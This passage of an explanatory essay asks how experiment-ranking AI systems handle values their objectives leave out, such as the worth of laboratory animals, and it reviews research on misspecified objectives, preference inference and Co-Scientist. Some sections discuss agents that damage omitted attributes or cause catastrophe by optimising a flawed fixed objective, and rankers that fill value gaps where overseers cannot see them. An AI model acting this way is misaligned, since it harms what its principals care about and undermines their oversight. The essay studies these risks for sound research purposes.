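The conference reviewers of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper generally liked it but were concerned about how well it applies to real settings. That concern is stronger for a ranker, since one ranking of these tests can use up at most 40 animals. But the theorem treats the machine as a black box, so the mathematics is the same even if the ranker only prints a list. If technicians always run the top test, and people keep designing new tests that score well, the laboratory as a whole starts to resemble the machine in the model, and the first step might look like test D.

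The paper also considers two remedies. The first is to hold constant everything the objective omits. A ranker could do this by comparing only tests that use the same number of animals, but that requires identifying animal use as something to hold constant, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is difficult when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. The second is to let the principal revise the objective at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because a machine could do enormous damage to an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, and the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. But if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for the principal to react, and always works on the attributes that currently give her the most value for the resources they use, each round makes her better off.

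A ranker has an advantage here because the head can revise her list before each test. To revise it sensibly, she needs to know how many animals the last test used, which the ranking alone doesn't include.

### When a fixed objective leads to catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a much more capable agent with a fixed *consequentialist* objective, one that scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. The agent knows its environment and carries out whatever plan scores best. Its objective differs somewhat from the designer's real preferences.

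Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The first is an agent that acts with no information about the world or the designer's wishes. It does very little, good or bad; a robot controlled by an untrained network, for example, just falls over. The second is a highly capable agent that pursues an arbitrary objective. It does far worse, because it has the skill to change the world into something the designer would hate. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen safety level between the two.

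The theorem gives the minimum information the objective must contain about the designer's real preferences for the agent to stay above that level. The minimum is large when safe outcomes are rare, because picking one out takes many bits. It is also large when the designer can't tell in advance which outcomes will be attainable, because the objective then has to cover many alternatives.

In a simplified version of the model, outcomes are either safe or unsafe. Suppose 1% are safe, any given outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and the designer wants a safe result at least half the time. The objective must then carry at least 2.3 million bits about the designer's preferences, which is about 0.3 megabytes, less than many photographs. The argument for catastrophe therefore depends on the real numbers being much more extreme, and Marklund and colleagues think they are. For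 an AI agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem also assumes that learning how the designer values one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is a strong assumption, since a person who minds harming mice probably minds harming rats. A second theorem relaxes it by grouping outcomes with the same value. Marklund and colleagues argue that the amount of information required could still be impractically large, but they leave a fuller treatment for later.

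Very little of this applies to a ranker with three familiar tests. The theorem is about an agent that searches all possible plans and carries out the best one, whereas the laboratory's ranker searches a menu that people wrote, and people run the test. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even a poorly informed objective can be better than none if the agent's optimisation is limited by the right amount. A short menu is one way to limit it. But the protection comes from the menu being short and the tests being familiar, so a ranker that composed its own protocols from millions of possible steps would lose much of it, even if a technician still ran the top-ranked one. Marklund and colleagues also leave open whether their result covers systems that stop learning before release, since such systems aren't explicitly optimising anything when people use them.

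### Can a ranker leave the values to people?

A laboratory might hope to avoid these difficulties by having the ranker report only facts. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can report only facts, and their arguments apply quite well to the ranker.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't accept hypotheses without making value judgements. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, and deciding how bad is a value judgement. For example, people should want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

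Jeffrey answered that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. Suppose a scientist tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. The evidence that the batch is safe might be good enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate a pet monkey but too weak for a doctor who wants to vaccinate a child, so no single verdict suits both. If the scientist gives them the same probability, each can combine it with their own stakes.

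Rudner had anticipated this, arguing that to report a probability of 0.9, a scientist has to accept the hypothesis that it is 0.9, which also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that a scientist needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for this view. Another was that physics textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities to them.

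A threshold report is close to what Jeffrey wanted. The head and the funder can read the same line about 0.08 units per animal and reach different decisions, just as the doctor and the vet do. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* describes similar devices in ordinary science, such as giving a range or making a result conditional on a debatable assumption. The philosopher Gregor Betz has used such hedges to defend the idea that science can be value-free. Rudner's objection still has some force, because the 0.08 depends on a figure of 0.4 that somebody accepted.

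In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), Steele revived Rudner's conclusion with an argument about communication. Advisers have to report their results in some particular form, and Steele argues that this practical requirement forces them to make value judgements, whatever they privately believe. The same applies to a ranker. If the head wants each test marked "recommended" or "not recommended", the ranker has to decide how probable it must be that a test would come first before marking it "recommended". Raising that threshold means rejecting more good tests in order to run fewer bad ones.

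Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) dispute Rudner's argument in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* They argue that science's own standards are enough to set thresholds for evidence, and that bringing in social values would encourage wishful thinking. But they treat policy advice as a special case, where the practical version of Rudner's argument may well pose a problem. An experiment ranker advises someone who is about to act, so it falls under the same special case.

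The older defence of value-free science is even less use to a ranker, whose whole job is choosing what to study next. Rudner describes empiricists who agreed that values guide the choice of which problem to study, but who thought that choice came before science begins.

Jeffrey's proposal also starts too late to deal with missed gaps. The doctor and the vet already know that the question is about live virus, but in the laboratory someone has to decide which outcomes to model before there is any threshold to report. No ranker can model every effect of an experiment. Suppose Test A would occupy a shared microscope for a month and delay another group's work. If the ranker doesn't model the microscope, its line about 0.08 units per animal will be correct but incomplete, and the head will have no reason to ask about the other group.

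As an easy safeguard, the ranker can list the outcomes it modelled and report the size of the lead. The head can then compare A's lead of 3.2 units with costs missing from her list, but only if she thinks of them. She might not know what a month of the microscope is worth, but she may be confident that it is worth more than 3.2 units, since a whole run of Test B costs 8.

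## Filling gaps from what people write, choose and answer

A ranker that has found a gap can also try to fill it. Suppose it is unclear whether the head of the laboratory minds using animals, so the ranker gives equal probability to w = 0 and w = 0.2 units per animal. Test A is then worth either 16 or 8 units, an average of 12. Test B is worth 12.8 in both cases, so B now ranks above A. A single guess of w = 0.1 would give the same scores.

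The order of the tests now depends on the two probabilities. The ranker can estimate them from the list the head has already written, her past choices or instructions, or her answers to new questions.

### Treating the list as evidence

Working from the list takes none of the head's time. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written objective as evidence about what its designer wants, and not as the definition of it. They assume that designers tend to write objectives that work well in the situations they have in mind. The objective may then say little about any other situation. In symbols:

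P(t | g) ∝ P(t) × exp(β × V(t, g)) / Z(t)

Here g is the objective the designer wrote, t is one candidate for what she wants, and ∝ means "is proportional to". V(t, g) is how well a system that follows g would do, judged by t, in the situation she had in mind. β measures how good she is at writing objectives; if it is zero, her objective carries no information about what she wants. Z(t) is the sum of exp(β × V) over all the objectives she could have written, and P(t) is how plausible t was before she wrote g.

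Suppose the head wrote her list when only Tests B and C were available. Neither uses animals, so a ranker that followed the list would have picked B, which would have been worth 12.8 units to her whatever she thought of animals. The list therefore fits w = 0 and w = 0.2 equally well. The missing entry for animals is no evidence that she doesn't care about them, so the probabilities stay at one half each.

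Now suppose she wrote the list with Test A in front of her. For simplicity, assume she could have written only the real list, which leads to A, or one that penalizes the use of animals, which leads to B. A is worth 3.2 units more to her than B if w is 0, and 4.8 units less if w is 0.2. With β set at 0.5, she would leave animals off the list 83% of the time if w is 0 and 8% of the time if w is 0.2. The real list therefore raises the probability that w is 0 from 50% to 91%. A ranks first again, with an average of about 15.3 units.

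The same list gives two different rankings depending on which tests we assume she was thinking of. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because the flashy packaging caught her eye, without noticing the cheaper packet beside it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and paying more. In the paper's simulations, misjudging the options often made no difference, and the median loss was zero for every type of mistake tested. But in the worst type, the largest losses were about ten times those of the most similar types, and a robot could infer the opposite of the truth. If the head forgot about animals, a ranker that assumes she considered them will give 91%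 probability to a judgement she never made.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on a simulated robot crossing a map to reach a target. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the designer's objective rewarded reaching the target while preferring dirt to grass. The test map was 5% lava, which the designer hadn't thought of. Following the objective literally could take the robot through the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot treated many different values for lava as plausible, since any of them would have led to the same behaviour on the training map, and it planned a route around the lava.

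This worked reliably when the robot had a separate indicator for lava. It worked about as well when the robot had only 50 raw readings for each square and the designer had fitted the objective to those readings. Every method did much worse when a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets first labelled the squares, because it sometimes labelled lava as a target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot plan for the worst of the plausible values, because the inference alone would not have kept it safe. Averaging over the possible values gives the same plan as using their mean, as with the guess of 0.1, so the robot's uncertainty would not affect the plan.

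This kind of caution needs a reference point, and the choice of reference point can change which test the ranker picks. Compared with running no test, A's worst case is a gain of 8 units and B's is a gain of 12.8, so a cautious ranker picks B. Compared with running A, B's worst case is a loss of 3.2 units and A's is zero, so the same ranker picks A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. The one that worked best was what the robot would have encountered on the training map, though they expected the right choice to vary with the situation. They also note that a cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, and suggest using the uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

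### Past choices and written instructions

The head's past choices may also provide evidence, or she could write the ranker a paragraph of instructions. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared these two sources using 267 adults in the United States. Each person chose between two lotteries 13 times, wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf, and then made 13 more choices between similar lotteries. Real money depended on how well the AI chose, so participants had a reason to write carefully.

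One copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, tried to predict the later choices from the earlier ones, and another copy tried to do so from the instructions.

| What the AI received | Later choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

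The choices did better than the instructions by a small but statistically significant margin. Two choices were enough to match the instructions, provided they weren't from the easy questions. Neither was a huge improvement on knowing nothing about the person.

The third row suggests that text can convey almost all the information that choices do, but that people have trouble writing such text. The AI's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, and the people's averaged 239. The AI also used words such as "expected" and "value" far more often, while people wrote more about the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning.

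Person by person, choices worked better for 46%, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. The gap was not significant among people whose choices fitted expected-utility theory, and it grew with the number of times a person departed from the theory. For example, someone might prefer a sure sum to an 80% chance of a larger one, but also prefer a 20% chance of the larger sum to a 25% chance of the smaller. Under the theory, dividing both chances by four shouldn't change the preference. Each such departure was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for instructions and 2.6 for choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that such preferences may have more parts to describe.

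People were also poor at judging which source suited them. Excluding ties, 56% handed their decisions to the AI that predicted them better, which is not significantly more than half. So the head's confidence in her own instructions would be weak evidence that they describe her well.

If the ranker has both sources and they disagree, it has to choose which to follow. When they disagreed, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. A laboratory that changed models could therefore unintentionally change how much weight her instructions get.

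The lottery results may not carry over well to the laboratory. Each lottery showed every prize and its probability, so no term had been forgotten, as the animals were. The study also scored each AI by whether it matched people's later choices, so if someone made the same mistake in both rounds, an AI that copied it was scored as correct.

### What a question is worth

The ranker could ask the head whether an animal is worth 0 or 0.2 units to her. It can calculate the value of asking in the same way as the value of a test, with her answer in place of the test result. If she says 0, the laboratory runs Test A, for an expected 16 units. If she says 0.2, it runs Test B, for an expected 12.8. The average is 14.4, compared with at most 12.8 without asking. A truthful answer is therefore worth 1.6 units, and the ranker should ask if interrupting her loses less than that.

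The value of the answer depends on which tests are available. If Test D, which scores 19 − 100w, is also available, the same answer is worth 3.1 units, because the laboratory could run D if she didn't mind using animals. The value also depends on how reliable she is. With the original tests, the value falls from 1.6 to 1.2 if she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If she is wrong 40% of the time, her answer is worth nothing, because B would be at least as good as A whatever she said. These figures assume that the question doesn't change what she values, as a leading question might.

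Some questions provide no information even when the answer is perfectly reliable. For example, asking her to choose between Test A and no test would reveal nothing about w, because she would choose A at either value.

A question about options that nobody would pick can still reveal what a person values. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a traveller who would pay three dollars to avoid an overnight flight. She never writes this down, because the flight her program picks during testing happens to leave in the daytime. The program then has her choose between two objectives, one that leads to a $6 overnight flight and one that leads to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the best flight on offer, but choosing the second shows that she cares about more than price. In simulations, small questions picked at random led to better decisions on new problems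 than inverse reward design alone, after as few as five answers.

Picking the questions by information gain, as Mindermann and colleagues did, worked better still. But this criterion can favour a question that won't affect any decision, as with Test C. They also point out that the method can't learn the weight of something that never appears in the training situation. If the ranker asks the head only about Tests B and C, it can't learn from her answers how she values animals.

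### Choosing questions and experiments together

In the method of Lin and colleagues, called *Bayesian optimisation with preference exploration*, questions are chosen for their effect on the decision. It uses two statistical models, one of what each experiment would produce and one of how much the person values each outcome. Both are Gaussian processes, which give every point a best estimate and a margin of uncertainty. The method works as follows:

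1. Run a first batch of experiments and fit the outcome model to the results.
2. Draw one plausible version of the outcome model, so that the questions are about outcomes the experiments might really produce.
3. Show the person two of those outcomes and ask which is better.
4. Update the utility model. It allows for mistakes and treats them as more likely when the two outcomes are close in value.
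5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for as many questions as the person will answer, then use both models to choose the next batch of experiments.

The rule for picking a pair in step 3 is to maximise the expected utility of the better option:

EUBO(y₁, y₂) = E[max{g(y₁), g(y₂)}]

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two outcomes, g is the person's utility, and the average is over all the possibilities for g under the model. In the laboratory, the pair of Tests A and B scores 14.4, B paired with no test scores 12.8, and A paired with no test scores 12, so the ranker asks about A and B.

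The rule uses only the two options in the question, but Lin and colleagues prove that it finds the most valuable question when answers contain no errors. The question comparing A and B has the value of 1.6 units calculated above. Calculating every question's value directly is much slower, because the program must find the best decision after each possible answer. If the person makes mistakes, the rule may miss the best question, but the loss is at most about 0.43 times the model's noise setting. A ranker that works this way chooses questions for their effect on a later decision, which matters for whether it counts as goal-directed.

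The rule for picking experiments in step 5 averages over uncertainty about both the outcomes and the person's values. It scores a new experiment by its expected improvement over the best outcome so far, counting any shortfall as zero. If the best outcome so far is worth 12.8, and a new one is equally likely to be worth 16 or 8, the score is half of 3.2, or 1.6. The method can ignore how much worse the new outcome might be because the person sees all the outcomes at the end and keeps the best design.

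That makes sense for designing a car, where nobody has to build the rejected designs. It makes less sense for the laboratory, because the animals in Test A are gone even if the head later wishes she had run Test B. An experiment ranker that used this rule would need to subtract the experiment's harm, which requires the missing value for animals.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on simulated problems with three to nine outcomes each, including vehicle safety and the design of a car's cabin. Their simulated person picked the worse option 10% of the time. With 75 questions in three rounds, the method found better designs than the other ways of asking, and only a program that knew the true utility did better. Asking all 75 questions in one sitting worked about as well, which would suit a busy laboratory head.

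Wang, Branke and Poloczek (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*, object to the constant 10% error rate, because people make more mistakes when two options are nearly equal. That should help the ranker, since those mistakes lose little utility. If an animal is worth 0.07 units to the head, picking B over A by mistake loses only 0.4. Wang and colleagues also show people only outcomes that experiments have already produced, so nobody chooses an outcome that turns out to be unavailable.

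Their own method assumes that more of a good outcome is never worse, and it beat the earlier methods in their tests. This assumption lets the program learn faster, but somebody has to check that it is true. As with the Pareto front, the assumption fails for outcomes such as stiffness unless the researcher first redefines them as distance from a target.

### Answers in ordinary language

Seventy-five comparisons is a lot to ask for, and each one gives little information. The head could convey much more in a sentence, such as "I'd use animals only if no other test would settle it". *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin et al., 2026) uses a language model to turn free-text answers like this into comparisons. After each round of experiments, the model asks the person a few questions. It then reads all the answers so far and, for pairs of outcomes, labels the one it thinks the person would prefer. A Gaussian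 process learns from those labels, and a standard rule uses it to choose the next experiments.

Across ten test problems, LILO generally found good designs faster than methods that used comparisons, and even than a method that received exact utility scores for a few outcomes. One free-text message per round could do better than 8 to 16 comparisons or scores. The advantage was largest in the early rounds and shrank as the other methods collected more data. Having the language model compare pairs of outcomes worked better than having it score each one.

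This result seems to conflict with the lottery experiment, where the AI learned more from people's choices than from their words. A likely reason is that LILO's tests involved no people. A second language model played the decision maker and could consult a written description of the true utility, so it could always put its preferences into words. In the main tests, Llama 3.3 played both parts, which may have made misunderstandings rarer. Ellis and Huang's participants had no such description, and they wrote their instructions without being asked follow-up questions. LILO's questions might help real people express themselves better, but Kobalczyk and colleagues leave studies with people for later.

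The comparisons also depend on how the language model interprets the answers. Suppose the head says she would use animals only when no other test would settle the matter. Before the language model can label the pair, it has to determine whether Test B's 80% accuracy is enough to settle it. The Gaussian process can allow for random errors in the labels, but if the language model misread her sentence the same way every time, the Gaussian process would learn the wrong value.

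### Values or mistakes?

Suppose the head once chose Test A over Test B. Her choice could mean that she doesn't mind using animals, or that she minds quite a lot but was wrong about Test B. If she was right about how accurate Test B is, her choice implies that an animal is worth less than 0.08 units to her. But if she wrongly believed that Test B is right only 70% of the time, B would have seemed to be worth 5.2 units. A is worth 8 units even if she values an animal at 0.2, so she would still have chosen A.

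The main objection to learning values from behaviour is that behaviour alone doesn't determine what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a very general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a *reward*, which is what she wants, and a *planner*, which is how she turns her wants into actions, including her biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward is. More observation doesn't help, since the result holds even if the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

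Normally, a scientist faced with many explanations would prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that this doesn't help either. Three absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit:

- She wants nothing and just happens to act this way.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and does it perfectly.
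- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and is perfectly bad at getting it.

Any sensible explanation also has an alternative, about as simple, in which she wants the opposite and tends to act against what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, though they don't prove, that the sensible explanations are more complicated than the absurd ones. A sensible explanation has to include details such as why an irrelevant number sways people more when they are pricing chocolate than when they are pricing wine.

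So every method in this section has to add an assumption about how people's behavior reflects their values. Inverse reward design assumes that people write objectives that work in the cases they have in mind. Lin and colleagues assume that wrong answers are random, so a head who always underrated Test B would mislead their model. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, because observation can't supply them. They don't consider the problem hopeless, since people often agree about each other's wants and mistakes and so must share some assumptions of this kind.

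One reply is that a ranker can state its assumptions for people to test. Someone could tell the head of the laboratory that Test B is right 80% of the time and let her choose again. If she switches to B, her first choice probably came from the mistake. If she stays with A, she probably doesn't mind using the animals. This test is sensible and would often be good enough, but it still assumes that her second choice reflects her values rather than, say, a wish to agree with whoever corrected her.

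Researchers have tried similar tests on a larger scale. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A program that assumes the wrong bias might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. Shah and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to learn simulated people's biases, either from tasks with known rewards or by assuming that the people planned fairly well. Learning the biases helped somewhat, but the network's planning errors outweighed the benefit. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also uses tasks with known rewards, but trains a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour.

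A known bias can even make it easier to infer what someone wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example where a rational person would walk away from a hole whichever of two rewards was larger, so an observer couldn't tell which one was. An optimist would take the risk and head for the larger reward, revealing which it is.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a tiny error in the assumed model of a person can cause a very large error in the inferred values. But their example is contrived, because it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the points the program observes. They also prove that if behaviour responds to values smoothly enough, the expected squared error in the inferred values is at most a constant times the error in the model. Roughly, smoothness means that making chocolate more rewarding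 never turns someone who prefers chocolate into someone who prefers vanilla. Simulations and a test with real people's play in a simple video game supported this more hopeful result.

However, Hong and colleagues assume that, given a correct model of the person, the data would identify a single true set of values. They say this is a strong assumption, which they make to separate the two problems. Their result therefore doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because someone still has to say what counts as a mistake before a model of mistakes can become more accurate.

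Checking predictions can't settle that question, since all the absurd explanations predict the head's behaviour perfectly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that an economic model can fit people's behaviour perfectly and still have the wrong rewards, and that its predictions may then fail when circumstances change. A ranker that only has to predict the head's choices among familiar tests may still do well without a correct explanation of them. But if it is supposed to correct her mistakes, it has to identify which of her choices were mistakes.

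Tasks with known rewards help only if what the ranker learns from them about how a person plans also applies to tasks with unknown rewards. A researcher can know what a player wants in a video game, because the researcher sets the points, but nobody sets how much a person values a laboratory animal. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, but acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. People also change over time, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on modelling human error treats their behaviour as fixed. A head who gradually learned to trust Test B would choose it more often, and a ranker that treated her behaviour as fixed might conclude that she had always cared about animals a little.

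The ranker can at least print its assumptions next to the values it fills in. For the head's list, it could report that w is probably 0 if she had Test A in mind when she wrote it, and that the list gives no evidence about w if she didn't. She probably remembers whether she had Test A in mind.

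## How language models fill gaps when they rank research

With all the methods in the previous section, a person could inspect the missing value w, the worth of an animal, because the ranker stored probabilities for it. If the laboratory instead gives its list and its tests to a language model and asks for a ranking, the model returns an order and a few paragraphs of reasons, which may not mention animals. Unless someone asks, it usually gives no number for w, no distribution over possible values, and no note that the list left anything out.

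The order still implies a value. If the model accepts the laboratory's other figures and ranks Test B above Test A, it in effect values an animal at more than 0.08 units.

### Co-Scientist's tournament

Google's Co-Scientist is a useful real case because its designers published the prompts. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a system in which many copies of Gemini, Google's language model, propose research hypotheses, review them and rank them. It ranks hypotheses and research proposals, not single experiments, but it meets the same kinds of gap. It works roughly like this:

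1. A scientist writes a research goal in plain language, from a single sentence to a long document with papers attached.
2. The system turns the goal into a short configuration that lists preferences, constraints and the attributes to judge by.
3. Some copies of the model generate hypotheses and others review them.
4. Each hypothesis enters a tournament with a rating of 1200. The model compares two hypotheses at a time, and the ratings change with the results, as in the Elo system for chess players. Top-ranked pairs get a simulated debate between experts, usually of three to five turns. Lower-ranked pairs get a single comparison.
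5. The scientist receives a ranked list and an overview, and decides what to test.

Gap-filling can start at step 2. In the published example, a scientist asks for a novel hypothesis about how a chemical change to one protein causes ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and a feasible experiment to test it. The configuration lists two attributes, novelty and feasibility, and two constraints, that the hypothesis should be correct and that it should be novel. The scientist asked for both attributes, though for feasibility only in the experiment. Correctness is an addition, but a scientist would be unlikely to object to it. Neither the goal nor the configuration mentions cost, time or animals.

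The designers supply five default criteria: fit with the goal, plausibility, novelty, testability and safety. The user can add criteria and constraints, review hypotheses, or enter some of their own. The debate prompt has slots for the user's goal and preferences, followed by a fixed list of considerations without weights: correctness, usefulness, detail, novelty and "desirability for implementation". If one proposal is more novel and the other is more likely to be right, the model has to weigh novelty against correctness during the debate, and it may weigh them differently in the next match. "Desirability for implementation" leaves the most to the model, because judging it requires nearly the whole utility.

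The ratings don't help recover the weights. Under the standard Elo formula, a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning the next match. The lead doesn't measure how much better the winner is, so nobody can use it to calculate the value of a mouse.

Gottweis and colleagues found some evidence that the tournament picks good answers. On a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, higher-rated answers were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct 78.4% of the time. But those questions have one right answer regardless of anyone's values, so the result doesn't show how the system handles trade-offs. In a more relevant test, experts ranked the output of four AI systems on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist came first, but its average rank of 2.36 was close to the 2.5 expected by chance.

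The system keeps a better record than most, logging all its activity and the reasons for each decision. But if animals never come up in a debate, they won't appear in the log, and an auditor who reads all of it will find no sign of a gap.

The design can also turn a judgement made in some reviews into a rule for later ones. One copy of the model summarises recurring criticisms, and the system adds this summary to the other copies' prompts. In the paper's example, the model might notice in 90% of its reviews that an ALS drug can't get from the blood into the brain, and the summary makes sure that it checks for this in all later reviews. This is useful, but a preference for cheap experiments could spread in the same way, even if the scientist never mentioned cost.

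People still make the final choice. In a leukaemia study, oncologists chose five drugs for laboratory tests from the thirty top-ranked candidates. Writing the goal for that work took less than an hour, and the final selection took about three hours. The experts could correct the order of those thirty, but they could not correct the ranking that had excluded the other candidates.

### Rubrics put some of the values in writing

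Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) wrote down more of their criteria in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They were training a model to write research plans, but their rubric scores could also be used to rank plans. A language model read thousands of published papers and extracted from each a research goal and ten rubric items that a good plan should satisfy. One goal was to improve the documentation that language models use to operate software tools. Half of its rubric items check for things the goal asks for, such as full automation, and the rest check for things it doesn't mention, such as a rule for when to stop revising.

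The grader also has seven general guidelines, including that the plan should be cost-efficient and raise no ethical issues. An item counts as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan breaks none of the guidelines. The plan's score is the fraction of items satisfied, so each item is worth a tenth. An ethical problem confined to one item's part of the plan lowers the score by a tenth, and so does vague wording there. Few laboratories would choose to give the two problems equal weight, but they can read the scoring rule and object to it.

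Machine-learning experts approved 84% of the rubric items and preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of goals, so the unstated items are mostly sensible. They are based on the work done in published papers, which is a reasonable guide to good practice but a poor one to what this particular head thinks about mice.

During training, the model has no access to the rubric. To score well, it has to infer the half of the rubric that the goal leaves out, so the training directly rewards filling gaps. The model still fills gaps when a laboratory later uses it, but there is no longer a rubric to score the results. Goel and colleagues say that human researchers still judge scientific novelty and value, and put those judgements in the goal, but this can be true only of the judgements that researchers remember to include.

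### How often models guess right

In their experiments on unstated requirements, Yang and colleagues used sixty requirements, twenty for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt in the main experiment stated ten of a task's requirements and left out the other ten. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by an average of 22.6%.

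Models were much better at guessing unstated requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, than conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations, such as a warning about bad weather. They almost always met the requirement in 70.7% of format cases and 22.9% of conditional cases. The head's rule that she would use animals only if no other test would settle the question is conditional. If she forgot to write it down, it would be the kind of rule these models were worst at guessing.

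Performance also varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another when the models had to guess a requirement as when it was stated. When a new version of a model replaced an old one, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost double the rate for stated ones.

Stating every requirement in the prompt can make a model worse at meeting them. When Yang and colleagues put more requirements into one prompt, accuracy on them fell by as much as 19%, though newer models probably handle long lists better. One of the paper's solutions was a program that decides which requirements to state and leaves out those the model already meets. This raised accuracy and shortened the prompts. With a ranker, however, the values that the model guesses correctly would never be written down, and people might not notice when the next version guesses differently. The paper recommends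 monitoring the unstated requirements as well.

### When every sample agrees

A natural way to look for a gap is to ask a language model the same question several times. If the request can be read in more than one way, the answers should differ.

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) tested this assumption on Python programming tasks. One task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. The models consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's author wanted the largest whole number. For the main experiment, the researchers used versions of standard tasks that other people had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B) wrote up to 25 programs for each task, and the researchers checked whether the programs behaved differently.

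On 50% to 73% of altered tasks from MBPP, a set of short programming problems for beginners, a model's first ten programs all behaved identically. With 25 programs, the range was 24% to 62%. Agreeing on one reading is harmless if it is the right one, but the models settled on a single wrong answer on 23% to 55% of the altered tasks, compared with about one in ten of the original tasks.

This undermines systems that ask the user a question only when their samples disagree. In a simulation with GPT-4.1-mini, the system wrote a wrong program without asking a question for 11% to 50% of the altered tasks, depending on the set. Asking questions raised the share of correct programs on the ambiguous MBPP tasks from 36% to 51%, still well below the 76% on the original wording.

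Disagreement is still worth looking for, since the altered tasks produced almost three times as much of it on average. The problem was smaller on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, two other sets whose descriptions include worked examples. A head who added one or two past decisions to her instructions might get a similar benefit.

Agreement between samples is also statistically weak evidence. If ten samples agree, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of the next one differing is below about 26%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 samples, all agreeing. Even then, the samples show only how the model interprets the request, and the head may interpret it differently.

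Different interpretations can be even harder to detect in a ranking than in a program. Two programs based on different interpretations will usually behave differently on some input, but there are only two ways to order Tests A and B. Samples that set w to 0.1, 0.2 and 5 would all rank B first. The laboratory could therefore see perfect agreement about the order even if the model had no settled view about animals.

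How often this happens is unknown, because neither set of experiments involved ranking research. The closest evidence comes from *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked scientists who had recently posted preprints to rate AI-generated hypotheses based on the scientists' own papers, and collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings. They then gave language models the same task. The models' ratings correlated only weakly with the scientists' (at most 0.35) and clustered in the upper middle of the scale. When the models compared two hypotheses directly, they picked the one the scientist had rated as more novel 53% to 61% of the time, and their choices shifted when the researchers rephrased the question in a logically equivalent way.

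That sounds worse than it is, since human reviewers of conference papers agreed with one another only 61% of the time. The models in the study are also no longer the best available. But the sensitivity to wording is a bad sign, because rewording a request without changing its meaning should not change the ranking. The models also rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. Bao and colleagues did not test Co-Scientist, but if it has the same bias, scientists who enter their own ideas in its tournament would start at a disadvantage.

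### Where the filled-in values come from

Some of the values come from designers, as in Co-Scientist's fixed list, some from published papers, as in the rubrics, and others from training. Yang and colleagues suggest that models guess format requirements well because developers build in formatting habits. Models may also pick up habits from the scientific literature. Bao and colleagues found that language models proposed hypotheses of no effect far less often than human authors did, possibly because journals publish few of them. A ranker with the same habit might undervalue a test likely to find no effect.

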